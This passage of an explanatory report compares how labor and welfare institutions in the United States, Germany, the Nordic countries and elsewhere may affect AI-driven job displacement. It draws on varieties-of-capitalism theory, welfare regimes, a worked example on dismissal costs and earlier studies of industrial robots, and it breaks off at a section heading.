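# How National Labor and Welfare Institutions May Shape Responses to AI-Driven Job Disruption

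## What kinds of national labor and welfare system are there?

Labor and welfare institutions are the laws, organizations and customs that determine how easily firms can dismiss workers, who bargains over pay, who pays for training and what people live on between jobs. Rich democracies differ on all of these, and the differences long predate generative AI. Comparative political economy, the study of how countries organize capitalism, has two standard ways of classifying them. One groups economies by how firms deal with workers, investors and each other, and the other groups welfare states by what they do for people who cannot live on a wage.

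### One clerk in three countries

A claims clerk at an insurance company might spend ten years reading incoming forms, checking them against policies and typing up the results, and then have an AI system take over nearly all of that work.

In the United States, management decides what happens to the clerk. The political economists Hall and Soskice, in *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), describe American managers as having "substantial freedom to hire and fire" and no obligation to set up a body that represents employees. A union is unlikely to step in, since just under 6% of private-sector workers belong to one, according to *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a policy framework on AI and work from Brookings, a Washington think tank. The clerk probably loses the job fairly soon, draws a modest benefit and starts looking for another job.

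A German insurer would have to deal with its works council, a committee of elected employees with considerable power over layoffs and working conditions. The insurer could still dismiss the clerk, but the council makes dismissal slower and more expensive, so the insurer has more reason to find the clerk other duties, or to wait and leave the next vacancy unfilled. If the clerk loses the job, social insurance pays a benefit that depends on past contributions.

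Denmark combines relatively easy hiring and firing with generous unemployment assistance and active help in finding new work, a mix known as flexicurity. The Danish clerk may therefore be laid off about as quickly as the American one, but with more income and a public agency helping with the job search.

These are typical cases, and a different contract, employer or age could change any of them.

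### Exposure, displacement and augmentation

Clerks are a fair example because their work ranks near the top on most measures of AI exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks AI could speed up or perform. The United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO) sorts occupations into four levels by how automatable their tasks are. *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) summarizes the results, reporting that about a quarter of the world's workers hold jobs with some exposure and 3.3% are in the highest level. Clerical and digital jobs score highest, and women face more risk than men. UN News covered the same study in *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025), with a headline that named transformation, not replacement, as the real risk.

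*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, treats estimates of exposure to AI as an upper bound on how much automation current models could bring. One early study it cites found that GPT-4, with the software likely to be built around it, could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46% of workers. Workers whose tasks speed up may still keep their jobs, so exposure doesn't measure job losses. Such an upper bound also applies only to the models the researchers considered, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

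Displacement means that the technology does the work and fewer people have jobs as a result. Tawil gives the example of a supermarket where four kiosks replace four cashiers and one employee watches over the kiosks, so output per worker rises while employment falls. Augmentation means that workers keep the task and do more or better work with the machine's help. In a trial at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, individual employees with AI matched whole teams without it on product-innovation problems. The AI augmented the individual employees, but it could still lead to displacement if the company decided that it no longer needed whole teams. The trial can't show whether that would happen. It depends largely on whether customers want more of what the firm makes, and partly on the rules and habits under which the firm operates.

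### Two types of market economy

Hall and Soskice compare countries by how firms get cooperation, in five areas, from people they cannot simply command. In a liberal market economy, firms coordinate mainly through markets and contracts. In a coordinated market economy, they rely heavily on employer associations, unions and long-term relationships. The main examples are the United States for the first type and Germany for the second, both as they stood around 2000.

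The first area is industrial relations, the bargaining over pay and conditions. German unions and employer associations bargain for an entire industry, so people with equivalent skills earn similar wages wherever they work, and firms have little to gain by poaching from one another. American firms mostly negotiate with workers individually. These differences also affect training. The German associations and unions jointly supervise a subsidized apprenticeship system and press large firms to take apprentices. An American firm that paid for apprenticeships couldn't be sure that a competitor wouldn't hire the graduates away, so firms leave most vocational training to schools and colleges.

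Corporate governance, in this scheme, mainly concerns how firms get money and on what terms. Investors in a large American company judge it by public information, above all current earnings, and a fall in its market value exposes it to a hostile takeover. German investors have also been able to learn about a company through suppliers, clients, cross-shareholdings and industry associations, which tell them enough to keep their money in it through a bad year. Relations between firms differ too. German companies often share research and agree on technical standards, while American companies buy licenses, write tight contracts and gain expertise by hiring engineers who have it.

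The fifth area, relations with employees inside the firm, is the one our clerk would notice. German managers rarely act alone, because they need agreement from a supervisory board on which employees have seats and must also deal with a works council. American executives can usually impose a new strategy themselves.

These arrangements support one another, which is why countries do not mix them at random. Institutional complementarity means that one institution works better because another is present. For example, patient finance supports long-term jobs because a firm can promise to keep its staff through a slump only if its investors will accept lower profits. Hall and Soskice cite data from the economist Knetter on what exporters did when their currency rose and their goods became more expensive abroad. British firms tended to pass the increase on to customers, which protected their profits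 but lost them sales. German firms held their prices and accepted lower returns to keep their market share. Hall and Soskice argue that the British firms needed current profits to satisfy investors and could easily lay people off, whereas the German firms had the finance to wait and would have found layoffs difficult. If this is right, a country that copied German dismissal rules but kept American finance would not get the same results as Germany.

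Hall and Soskice count six large economies as liberal: the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Ireland. They count ten as coordinated: Germany, Japan, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland and Austria. France, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece and Turkey fall between the two types, and much of the rest of the world fits neither well. Countries within a group also differ. In Japan, firms coordinate within families of companies that cut across industries, and large employers have customarily offered many of their workers jobs for life.

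The two types are ends of a spectrum, and Hall and Soskice do not rank them. In their figures for 1985 to 1998, liberal economies on average grew faster than coordinated ones (3.2% a year against 2.3%) but had higher unemployment (8.9% against 6.1%). Critics consider the classification too static, and Germany in particular has changed since 2001.

### General and specific skills

Skills link types of economy to welfare states. *Social Protection and the Formation of Skills*, a chapter by Estevez-Abe, Iversen and Soskice in the same 2001 book, distinguishes general skills, which every employer recognizes, from specific skills, which lose much of their value outside one firm or industry. For example, a mathematics degree is general, a certified craft is specific to an industry, and familiarity with one car maker's products and machinery is specific to a firm.

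Their argument starts with a cautious worker who is deciding what to learn. Learning takes time and often means lower pay for a while, and the reward comes later, if the job lasts. Firm-specific skills, which only one employer wants, are therefore a risky investment, and the worker will hesitate to learn them without protection against dismissal.

Workers with industry-specific skills need a different kind of protection. A toolmaker can move to another toolmaking firm, so keeping one job matters less than keeping the skilled wage. Unemployment benefits help if they are close to previous pay, last long enough and allow the toolmaker to turn down work outside the trade. In a country with little of either protection, general skills are a worker's best insurance, and firms will then build their business around people who have them. American software start-ups, which draw on a mobile pool of university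 graduates, are one of the chapter's examples.

On this account, social protection can make some firms more competitive, whereas conventional economics had treated it mostly as a cost. In 1964 the economist Gary Becker offered the simpler view that employers will pay for firm-specific training themselves, because they need to pay only slightly more than the market wage to keep the worker afterwards. Estevez-Abe and colleagues accept this for minor skills, such as knowing an office's routines, but reject it where firm-specific skills are most of what a person can do, since the person's other skills then decay from lack of use. Our claims clerk may be closer to Becker's case than to theirs, so we should be cautious about applying a theory about manufacturing to office work.

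The evidence for the skills argument is also weaker than the reasoning behind it. *Protection of Mutual Interests?* (2008), a comparison of 21 countries, found very limited support for the claim that firm-specific skills are more common in coordinated economies. The coordinated countries differed widely from one another.

### Three welfare regimes

A welfare regime is a lasting pattern in how the state, the market and the family share the work of protecting people's incomes. In *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism*, the sociologist Esping-Andersen (1990) found three regimes among 18 rich democracies. Earlier researchers had mostly compared how much governments spent, which Esping-Andersen thought was misleading. Austria, for example, spent a large share of its budget on benefits for privileged civil servants, and British social spending grew under Margaret Thatcher almost entirely because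 unemployment was so high. Esping-Andersen instead judged welfare states by what their programs did, and thought two properties mattered most.

Decommodification is the degree to which people can keep an acceptable living standard without selling their labor. Esping-Andersen scored it for pensions, sickness pay and unemployment insurance as they stood in 1980. A program scored higher if people could qualify easily, start receiving benefits quickly and keep receiving them for a long time. The level of benefits relative to normal earnings counted double. Esping-Andersen then adjusted each score for the share of the relevant population that the program covered, reasoning that a generous benefit for a few people does little for the average worker.

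The other property is stratification, the social order that welfare programs create. They can put everyone in the same scheme, give each occupation its own, or mark out the poor as a separate group.

In the liberal regime, which is clearest in the United States, Canada and Australia, benefits are modest and often go only to people who can prove need. The government leaves everyone else to rely on private insurance, often with a tax subsidy. This divides those who depend on public aid from the majority who buy their own protection.

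The conservative regime, with Germany, Austria, France and Italy as its main cases, bases people's rights on their occupation and contributions, and it preserves differences of status. *The Three Political Economies of the Welfare State*, an article by Esping-Andersen from the same year, points out that France and Italy each had more than a hundred separate pension schemes. The churches also shaped this regime, and it leaves much of the care of children and other dependents to the family. In Germany at that time, people who had used up normal unemployment insurance could get further help only if their family could not provide it.

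Sweden and Norway are the clearest examples of the social democratic regime. Manual workers and professionals belong to one universal system, whose benefits rise with earnings and are good enough that the middle class does not turn to private alternatives. The state also provides extensive care for children and older people, which lets more women take paid work. This is expensive, so the system depends on having as many people as possible in work rather than on benefits.

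The table sets Hall and Soskice's types of economy beside Esping-Andersen's regimes and scores.

| Country | Type of economy | Welfare regime | Decommodification score, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Liberal | Liberal | 13.8 |
| Britain | Liberal | Close to liberal | 23.4 |
| France | In between | Conservative | 27.5 |
| Germany | Coordinated | Conservative | 27.7 |
| Switzerland | Coordinated | Close to liberal | 29.8 |
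| Denmark | Coordinated | Social democratic | 38.1 |
| Sweden | Coordinated | Social democratic | 39.1 |

The liberal economies match the liberal welfare states fairly well, but the coordinated economies do not match any single type of welfare state. Germany and Sweden both have strong unions and employer associations, yet a German's protection has depended much more on a record of steady employment than a Swede's. Denmark is hard to place in both schemes. Employers there can dismiss workers easily, which is unusual for a coordinated economy, and Esping-Andersen's article lists the country once as close to the liberal type and once as a candidate for the social democratic one. The groupings also change over time. In 1950, after its postwar reforms, Britain had the highest score of any country, and the high-scoring Scandinavian group did not yet exist.

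Most of the gap in total scores between the United States and Scandinavia came from pensions and sickness pay. For unemployment insurance alone, the United States scored 7.2, against 7.1 for Sweden, 7.9 for Germany and 8.1 for Denmark, even though American benefits then ran for at most six months and Danish ones for thirty. Coverage probably explains part of this, because unemployment insurance in Denmark and Sweden was voluntary and the index gives lower scores to schemes that leave people out. A country's regime is a poor guide to what a dismissed clerk will actually receive, which depends on the current rules on unemployment benefits.

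The two schools disagree about where welfare states come from. According to Phenomenal World (2020), followers of Hall and Soskice tend to trace social protection to employers who want skilled workers, while Esping-Andersen's tradition traces it to labor's strength in organizing against firms. Estevez-Abe and colleagues, however, say that their model is not meant to explain origins. The disagreement matters for AI because if protection depends on employers' need for specific skills, AI that makes those skills less valuable could weaken employers' support for it. If protection depends on organized labor, the danger is a decline in union strength.

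### Instruments and classes of policy

The same few instruments come up in every regime when jobs are at risk. Employment protection means the legal and contractual rules that make dismissal slower or more expensive. Co-determination is workers' legal right to take part in company decisions, through works councils or board seats. Under short-time work, the state replaces part of the pay that workers lose when a firm cuts hours instead of jobs. Active labor market policy is public spending on training, job search and placement, as opposed to cash benefits. The replacement rate is unemployment benefit as a share of previous pay, so a clerk who earned 3,000 euros a month and now receives 1,800 in benefit has a replacement rate of 60%.

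Brookings offers a broader grouping, with four classes of policy for AI and work, and it serves well enough for comparing countries.

"Brakes" slow the automation of jobs to give people time to adapt. In 2025, for example, Illinois prohibited using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Brookings says a brake need not discourage AI in general, and a college in Illinois can still use AI as long as a human does the teaching.

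"Steers" are policies that influence how employers adopt AI and which occupations workers choose. Governments could change taxes that favor buying software over hiring people, favor firms whose AI makes workers more valuable when they buy goods and services, or recruit more people into nursing and the building trades.

"Buffers" cushion the loss of a job. They include unemployment insurance and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. Brookings also counts retraining as a buffer, so the category covers more than income support.

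"Shifts" change the role of paid work through a shorter working week, a guaranteed income or a public fund that gives everyone a share in the wealth AI produces.

Brookings was writing about the United States, where many of these measures would need new laws. Some already exist in other countries under older names. A German works council can be a brake when it resists layoffs and a steer when it bargains over working conditions in an office that is introducing AI. Short-time work is a buffer that starts before anyone has lost a job. Danish flexicurity provides a large buffer but almost no brake.

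## How could institutions change what AI does to workers?

Even when an AI system can do most of a clerk's work, the employer must decide whether to buy it, how quickly to introduce it and what to do with the clerk. National institutions can affect those decisions through dismissal costs, the spread of wages, workers' skills and their rights within the firm. Scholars developed most of this reasoning before generative AI existed, and they had factories in mind more than offices.

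### Dismissal costs

Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who each cost €50,000 a year, and an AI system costing €300,000 a year can do the work of 20 of them. Eight clerks leave every year anyway, so the firm could get down to 80 without layoffs by hiring nobody for two and a half years.

If the firm dismisses 20 clerks at once, it saves €1 million a year in pay and spends €300,000 a year on the AI. Over two and a half years, it gains €1.75 million, minus the cost of the dismissals. If it waits for people to leave, an average of only ten of the 20 posts are empty over the same period. The firm then saves €1.25 million in pay, spends €750,000 on the AI and gains €0.5 million.

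The gap between the two plans is €1.25 million, or €62,500 for each of the 20 clerks, which is 15 months' pay. The firm therefore waits only if dismissing a clerk costs more than that. Fifteen months is also the average time a post would take to fall empty. The price of the AI doesn't affect the comparison because the firm pays it either way.

Both plans leave the firm with 80 clerks. But after a mass dismissal, the firm goes back to filling vacancies as they arise, while a firm that waits leaves 20 vacancies unfilled. High dismissal costs therefore protect current clerks but hurt the people who would have applied for those 20 vacancies, many of whom are looking for a first job.

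The legal minimum for notice and severance combined is usually well below 15 months' pay. Georgieff (2026), in *Recent trends in employment protection legislation*, a chapter for the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), puts the average notice period at 1.3 months and average severance at 1.1 months' pay for someone with four years in the job. After 20 years, the two total about six and a half months, so the insurer would still choose dismissal.

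Large companies often pay much more than the minimum, because they negotiate with unions and works councils and offer money to workers who volunteer to leave. *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity* (Coatanlem and Coste, 2025) estimates the real cost from the accounts of listed companies. For example, the chip maker Infineon reported €140 million for 500 job cuts in Germany. That is €280,000 per job, or about 50 months of the company's average salary. The table compares the paper's national averages with the 15-month threshold.

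| Country | Type of economy | Cost per dismissed worker, in months of pay | Cheaper plan for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Coordinated | 3.3 | Dismiss |
| United States | Liberal | 7 | Dismiss |
| Sweden | Coordinated | 10 | Dismiss |
| Britain | Liberal | 18 | Wait |
| Germany | Coordinated | 31 | Wait |
| Netherlands | Coordinated | 31 | Wait |
| France | In between | 38 | Wait |
| Italy | In between | 52 | Wait |
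| Spain | In between | 63 | Wait |

The costs don't follow the division between liberal and coordinated economies. Denmark and Sweden are on the same side of the threshold as the United States, while Britain is on the same side as Germany. The estimates are also rough, and probably high for a firm like the insurer. Each is based on 10 to 22 plans, all from listed companies and involving more than 100 layoffs. Three smaller Spanish companies paid only two to eight months. Coatanlem and Coste, who want looser dismissal rules for high earners, acknowledge that several of their figures are higher than what they have seen in practice.

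Firms can cut jobs more cheaply when workers are on temporary contracts. According to Georgieff, employers face few or no restrictions when a fixed-term contract reaches its end date, even in countries with strict rules for permanent staff. If 20 of the insurer's clerks had such contracts, it could let them expire. Strict protection for permanent workers can also encourage firms to hire on temporary contracts, so the job losses may fall on a less protected group.

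A simulation suggests that protecting workers from dismissal may reduce total job losses from AI, rather than only redistribute them. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) models 300 people competing for jobs at 25 firms with AI systems that cost 70% of the human wage. The arrival of AI left 12.2 fewer people in work on average. When dismissal was so expensive that no firm would choose it, the loss fell to 5.0, all from reduced hiring. The total fell because workers who would otherwise have been dismissed did not have to compete with AI for vacancies. When AI cost as much as a person, firms dismissed nobody, yet 27.7 fewer people had work because AI applicants took so many of the openings. Dismissal rules cannot prevent that kind of loss. The model uses stylized parameters and fixed wages, so its numbers do not describe any real country.

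Georgieff reports that many studies have found that strict rules reduce layoffs, hiring and voluntary departures. If only four of the insurer's clerks left each year instead of eight, waiting would take five years and the threshold would double to 30 months' pay.

Researchers disagree about how stricter employment protection affects total employment. TUAC's *Employment Protection Works* (2026), a brief from the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD, cites cross-country studies in which lower hiring and fewer job losses largely cancel out. The University of Marburg's *New Working Paper* (2026) reports that Koman and colleagues, using 164,048 yearly records of firms, found that stricter rules made employment steadier but lower.

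Job protection should support the pay of workers who keep their jobs, since they can bargain harder when firms can't easily dismiss them. TUAC cites an OECD study of a 2015 reform in Italy that weakened job protection in firms with more than 15 employees. Productivity in those firms rose by about 1% a year over the next five years, while labor's share of income fell by up to 0.7%.

Dismissal costs can also delay adoption. If the insurer's AI had cost €600,000 a year, dismissing staff immediately would still have gained the firm €1 million before severance, but buying the AI and waiting to cut staff would have lost it €250,000. A firm that found dismissal too expensive would do better to delay buying the AI.

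Canton (2026), in *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen*, used a 2025 survey of almost 15,000 firms to examine whether dismissal protection delays AI adoption. Firms were 9.5 percentage points less likely to use AI for each one-unit increase in the strictness of their country's collective dismissal rules. For cloud computing, the difference was 1.9 points and statistically insignificant. Canton, an economist at the European Commission, reasons that firms can add cloud storage without reorganizing work, whereas AI often requires them to reassign tasks. The gap in AI use between countries was widest among large firms, which have the most staff to reorganize.

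Canton also found a negative link between dismissal rules and digital security, of 9.9 points, almost the same as for AI. This makes the explanation less convincing, because it is hard to see why better security would require layoffs. Countries with strict rules may differ in some other way that slows both technologies. TUAC blames Europe's low investment in AI on fragmented capital markets and a shortage of venture capital, and points out that countries with very different dismissal rules invest similarly little. But low investment does not necessarily explain low use, since an insurer can use AI that somebody else has paid to develop.

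Many firms may not be choosing between people and AI. The European Central Bank (ECB) reported in 2026 that only 15% of the AI-using firms in its survey gave lower labor costs as a reason for using AI. The firms that gave this reason hired less and laid off more.

### Compressed wages

Where unions and employers bargain for whole industries, the lowest wages tend to be fairly high and the highest ones modest. This pattern, called wage compression, changes which jobs are worth automating. If a packing robot costs €30,000 a year and replaces one person, a firm will buy it if it pays packers €38,000 but not if it pays them €24,000. Wage compression also makes skilled workers relatively cheap to employ. In their research memo *Comparative political economy of technology adoption*, Gingrich and Wu (2024) therefore expect firms in such countries to favor technology that makes skilled workers more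 productive.

Compressed wages should speed up the automation of low-paid routine work and reduce hiring for it. Whether the packers then lose their jobs depends on dismissal costs and on whether the firm has other work for them. Pay should not fall for those who remain, because an industry-wide agreement prevents the firm from offering less. In a liberal economy, wages can fall until a person is cheaper than the machine, so more low-paid jobs remain, but at lower pay.

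*Rethinking country effects* (Lloyd and Payne, 2019) compares robotics and AI in Norway, where collective agreements covered about 70% of workers at the time, and Britain, where they covered only 26%. It draws on 25 interviews held in 2017 with researchers, funding bodies, employers' associations and unions. A representative of Norway's food and drink employers said high labor costs made it more profitable to replace workers with robots. In Britain, the head of the robotics association said companies had found it easier to "just hire a few more people." British interviewees said farms and food factories had put off investing partly because they could hire cheap, flexible workers, often from abroad. They also complained that companies wanted their money back within two years, which fits Hall and Soskice's account of impatient British finance.

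Lloyd and Payne conclude that technology was spreading faster in Norway than in Britain. Their background figures support this for digital technology, where Norway was among Europe's leaders in business use and Britain was only average. But Norway had fewer industrial robots, with 57 per 10,000 manufacturing employees, against 71 in Britain and 301 in Germany. Norway's small manufacturing sector may be part of the reason. High wages also cannot overcome technical limits, and Norwegian food companies lagged partly because robots struggled to handle soft items such as sandwiches.

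The interviews are better evidence about wages than about AI. In 2017, a Norwegian research director described AI as having "a lot of artificial and very little intelligence," a description that no longer fits current systems. Labor costs matter to firms as much now as they did then, but generative AI can do work that pays much better than the work a packing robot does. If wage compression makes lawyers and engineers relatively cheap, it should weaken the incentive to replace them. The same bargaining system could therefore speed up automation in a warehouse and slow it down in a law firm, with the effect on clerical work somewhere in between.

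### Co-determination

The political scientist Suzanne Berger visited a German factory where workers and managers had nicknamed a robotic device the "Green Hulk." The device let one worker do tasks that had previously taken two. The people Berger interviewed said it made the work less tiring, and the company had moved the displaced workers to new tasks. Gingrich and Wu cite this as an example of what institutions are supposed to do.

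A works council represents people who already work at the firm. It is likely to press for transfers, retraining and early retirement before compulsory layoffs, and to defend the pay of those who stay. It has less reason to defend vacancies, so hiring will probably fall more than existing employment.

Institutions could slow or speed up the adoption of AI. Negotiation takes time, but staff who expect to keep their jobs have less reason to obstruct a new system and may help make it work. Gingrich and Wu expect worker representatives on company boards to change how firms adopt technology, but they don't specify in which direction.

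German job cuts, whatever their cause, show what such bargaining can produce. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed with its works council to cut 23,000 jobs in Germany while ruling out compulsory redundancies until 2025. The car maker Opel cut jobs in stages from 2020, and each stage extended the remaining employees' protection against dismissal by two years. Coatanlem and Coste examined about 170 German plans to cut jobs from the past decade and found that companies expected to take a size-weighted average of 4.3 years to complete them. Only 11% expected to finish within a year, whereas American companies typically need weeks or months.

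A company can still cut jobs quickly if it pays enough. In December 2024 the software company SAP announced a plan to cut 3,479 German jobs by the following March, and 2,800 employees volunteered to retire early and another 600 to leave. Co-determination seems to have affected who left and the cost of the cuts here more than their speed. Co-determination also helps explain why German dismissals cost so much more than the legal minimum in most countries.

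Workers can also have a voice above the level of the firm. Lloyd and Payne describe how Norway's main union confederation, LO, and the main employers' confederation jointly pressed the government for a new industrial policy. An official of Britain's Trades Union Congress told them that British unions had no such guaranteed role in policymaking. Unions in both countries nevertheless favored automation, which they considered necessary for productivity. LO's representative said that if the welfare state provides a dignified life for people who cannot adapt, "we will say yes to your robots." If that attitude is typical, generous benefits may speed up adoption by giving unions less reason to resist it.

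### Skill systems

A firm that has spent years training a technician in its own methods loses that investment when it dismisses the technician, so it has a reason to retrain people for work that AI cannot do. Estevez-Abe and colleagues' theory of skills implies that such retraining should be more common in coordinated economies, where firms and workers invest more in specific skills. TUAC similarly defends long job tenure, arguing that high turnover can hinder technologies that depend on experience and tacit knowledge.

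If AI can suddenly reproduce a technician's specialized skill, the technician has few other skills to offer employers and would probably take a large pay cut after a layoff. Workers with general skills are easier to dismiss but can also find work elsewhere more easily. A liberal market economy, which relies more on general skills, should therefore see both more layoffs and more hiring. An apprenticeship system can keep giving young people a way into work, but only while employers still want the trade it teaches.

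Skills also feature in predictions about how quickly countries will adopt AI. Hall and Soskice argued that liberal economies are better at radical innovation, meaning entirely new products and processes, and coordinated ones at steadily improving what they already make. Lloyd and Payne found little sign that such an advantage had led to early use of AI at work in Britain, a liberal economy with strong university research. Norway's research was less impressive, but the country paid more attention to spreading technology among ordinary firms, and Norwegian interviewees were more confident that the training system would adapt.

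There is some evidence that the same technology threatens different amounts of work in the two kinds of economy. In a master's thesis, *Technology and the Future of Work*, Sidorov (2023) compared descriptions of American and German job tasks with the titles of AI patents. American jobs matched the patents about four times as closely as German ones. This measure is crude, and the gap could come from differences in how the two countries write job descriptions. It also ranked doctors among the most exposed workers, which Sidorov found suspicious because so much of their work is talking to patients. A 2016 OECD study by Arntz and colleagues, cited by Lloyd and Payne, is more persuasive because it used workers' own accounts of their tasks. Americans reported more routine work than Germans in the same occupations.

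This mechanism should protect the claims clerk less than a toolmaker, since the employer has invested less in the clerk's skills.

### From institutions to workers' sense of risk

Gingrich and Wu place these mechanisms in a longer chain. Institutions affect how firms adopt technology, and so what workers experience in their jobs. Those experiences affect how much risk workers see in technology, which affects the policies they support. Institutions can also act on the later links directly. For example, a good unemployment benefit should make the same threat less frightening, and voters who face little risk themselves may take cues from how their national economy works. If the whole chain holds, protected workers will fear technology less and support the institutions that protect them.

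Gingrich and Wu tested the first part with a European survey of working conditions in the 15 countries in the European Union before its eastern enlargement. They compared manufacturing workers, whose industry had adopted a lot of robots, after adjusting for age, education, experience and workplace size. Job quality was not consistently higher in countries with more coordinated wage bargaining. Workers in the Nordic countries and the Netherlands reported using more skill and discretion, as the theory predicts. But workers in Germany, Austria and Belgium reported less than those in France, Britain and Ireland, despite having much more say through unions and works councils.

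The second test used a 2020 OECD survey that asked people how likely they were to lose their jobs to technology. American, Italian and Greek manufacturing workers were more worried than those elsewhere, although the three countries have quite different institutions. Once Gingrich and Wu accounted for several factors at once, the differences between countries were mostly insignificant. Neither the replacement rate nor the quality of people's jobs had a significant effect.

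Support for particular policies varied between countries, but mainly among people who did not feel threatened. Those who did tended to want compensation wherever they lived.

Gingrich and Wu rightly call their approach crude. The working-conditions survey did not measure technology, so they used working in manufacturing as a proxy. The survey also left out the United States and Canada, so they gave both countries the average of the British and Irish scores. Such data could easily hide a real effect, and the survey of fears predates ChatGPT. Germany's result still fits the theory poorly, because Germany is the standard example of a coordinated economy and these were factory workers, the group its institutions should serve best. The Nordic countries stood out, but the degree of wage coordination does not explain why.

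### Factory institutions and office work

Industry-wide bargaining, apprenticeships and works councils are strongest in manufacturing, particularly in Germany, but generative AI mostly affects people who work at desks. Chauhan and Perera (2024), in *Artificial intelligence*, emphasize that AI, unlike earlier automation technologies, reaches higher-income workers whose jobs are not routine. In 2017, Lloyd and Payne's interviewees already considered finance and law the services most at risk, although employment in neither had fallen noticeably.

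This suggests that coordinated economies may not protect the workers most exposed to AI. A German toolmaker may have a strong union, a certified craft and an experienced works council, while a clerk at a small insurer may have none of these. If so, AI could displace German office workers almost as quickly as American ones, regardless of how factory workers fared when robots arrived. The survey evidence partly fits this, since professionals in Gingrich and Wu's data worried more about losing their jobs to technology than manufacturing workers did.

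Dismissal law is an important exception because it also covers office workers. Some of the highest costs that Coatanlem and Coste found were in banking, insurance and telecommunications. The Dutch insurer ASR paid 52 months' salary per job cut, and the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi paid 57 and 63 months in two rounds of cuts. White-collar workers have sometimes had better legal protection than manual workers. Austria gave manual workers the same notice periods as white-collar staff only in 2021, and Greece aligned notice and severance for the two groups in 2022, according to the OECD's policy brief *Recent trends in employment protection legislation*. The mismatch is therefore more serious for wage bargaining and skills than for dismissal costs.

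It is also less serious in the Nordic countries, where unions are strong well beyond manufacturing. Sweden has separate union confederations for salaried employees and for university graduates, and the large Nordic public sectors employ many of the people who do office work. Lloyd and Payne note that British unions are weak overall but have a stronger presence in the public sector and parts of manufacturing. A clerk at a British hospital may therefore have more support than one at a private insurer. In *Fewer jobs, better jobs* (2021), a later study of hospital transport robots in Norway and Scotland, Lloyd and Payne treat union influence as depending on sector as well as country.

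But strong white-collar unions do not necessarily keep people in the same job. In the worked example, dismissal costs 10 months' pay in Sweden, so the insurer would dismiss its 20 clerks at once, while in Germany it costs 31 months' pay, so the insurer would wait. A Swedish clerk with a powerful union could therefore lose the job sooner than a German clerk with a weak one, and would depend more on the benefits, retraining and job-search help the union had secured.

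## Did industrial robots affect Germany and the United States differently?

Industrial robots are the best-studied earlier case of one technology arriving in countries with different labor institutions. The main studies only cover 1990 to 2014, but they offer a test of whether those institutions changed what happened to workers. Most of them use sales data from the International Federation of Robotics, which counts a machine as an industrial robot if it works without an operator and firms can reprogram it for different tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. This definition excludes single-purpose machines such as elevators and textile looms.

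By 2014, Germany had 7.6 robots per thousand workers and the United States had 1.6, according to a 2017 column by four German economists that RIETI, a Japanese research institute, republished. Much of this gap came from Germany's larger manufacturing sector, which employed about 25% of workers, against less than 9% in the United States. Nearly all robots are in factories, so Germany had about 30 per thousand manufacturing workers and the United States had at least 18.

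### Predicting local exposure

The federation records robots by country and industry, but not by town. Researchers therefore predict how many robots an area received from the industries it had at the start. Suppose a country's car makers add 100 robots per thousand workers, roughly what German car makers did between 1994 and 2014, and no other industry adds any. A town where 20% of workers build cars then has a predicted exposure of 20 robots per thousand workers, and a town where 1% do has an exposure of one. With several industries, researchers add up the contributions:

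*Local exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local jobs × the robots it added nationally per thousand workers)*

They then compare job and wage growth in areas with high and low exposure, adjusting for differences such as workers' age and education.

A boom in car sales could distort this comparison, because car makers would buy robots and hire people at the same time. Researchers therefore use robot adoption in the same industries abroad to isolate the part of the increase that probably came from better robots. This method still works only if nothing else affected the same industries in all these countries at once.

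### American job losses

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) applied this method to the United States, where firms added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. In the average area, robots reduced wages by 0.77% and the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, compared with an area that had no exposure to them. The losses were largest in manufacturing but spread to construction, shops and personal services because people who had lost jobs or pay spent less locally.

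The national effect was smaller than the local effect because robots also made goods cheaper and raised profits in other areas. Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for this with a model of trade between areas. They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42%.

Their results do not depend on the car industry, and the most exposed areas had not already been falling behind between 1970 and 1990.

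### German factories and services

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues used the same method on 402 German counties from 1994 to 2014 in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021). Each robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but areas with more robots also gained about two jobs per robot outside manufacturing. Almost 90% of the gain was in services that businesses buy from each other, such as IT, cleaning and security. Some of these may be former factory jobs that moved to outside contractors.

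| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Years studied | 1990–2007 | 1994–2014 |
| Local jobs gained or lost per robot | −6 | +0.3 |
| Change in local wages per extra robot per thousand workers | −0.77% | −0.04% |

Neither German figure in the table is statistically different from zero. The separate estimates for factories and services are also imprecise, and neither is statistically significant by the more cautious of the paper's two methods. The net figure is more informative, because even the pessimistic end of its margin of error, a loss of about four jobs per robot, is smaller than the American estimate of six.

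People who already worked in German factories became more likely to stay with their original employer. Over 20 years, a worker in an industry at the 75th percentile of robot exposure spent 171 more days at the original plant than one in an industry at the 25th. Most of the extra time was in a different occupation, and workers who changed occupation within their plant tended to move into better-paid and less routine work. However, fewer people moved to other manufacturing plants, so workers who lost their jobs had trouble finding similar ones.

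About half of the loss in manufacturing jobs came from young people who found work in services instead of factories. In areas exposed to robots, more young workers had university degrees and fewer had completed apprenticeships. Dauth and colleagues think these young people may have been better off in the long run.

Average German wages barely changed, but some workers earned much less. Over the 20 years, machine operators in heavily exposed industries earned less than those in lightly exposed ones, by a total of about 41% of a year's pay. Engineers and managers did slightly better, if anything. The economists report in the RIETI column that robots raised productivity but not average wages, so labor's share of income fell and most of the gains went to owners. They suggest that unions and works councils accepted lower pay to save jobs. The 2021 paper complicates this explanation, because it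 found that workers who stayed at their plants earned more as they took on new tasks, while those who had to leave earned less.

### Testing the institutional explanation

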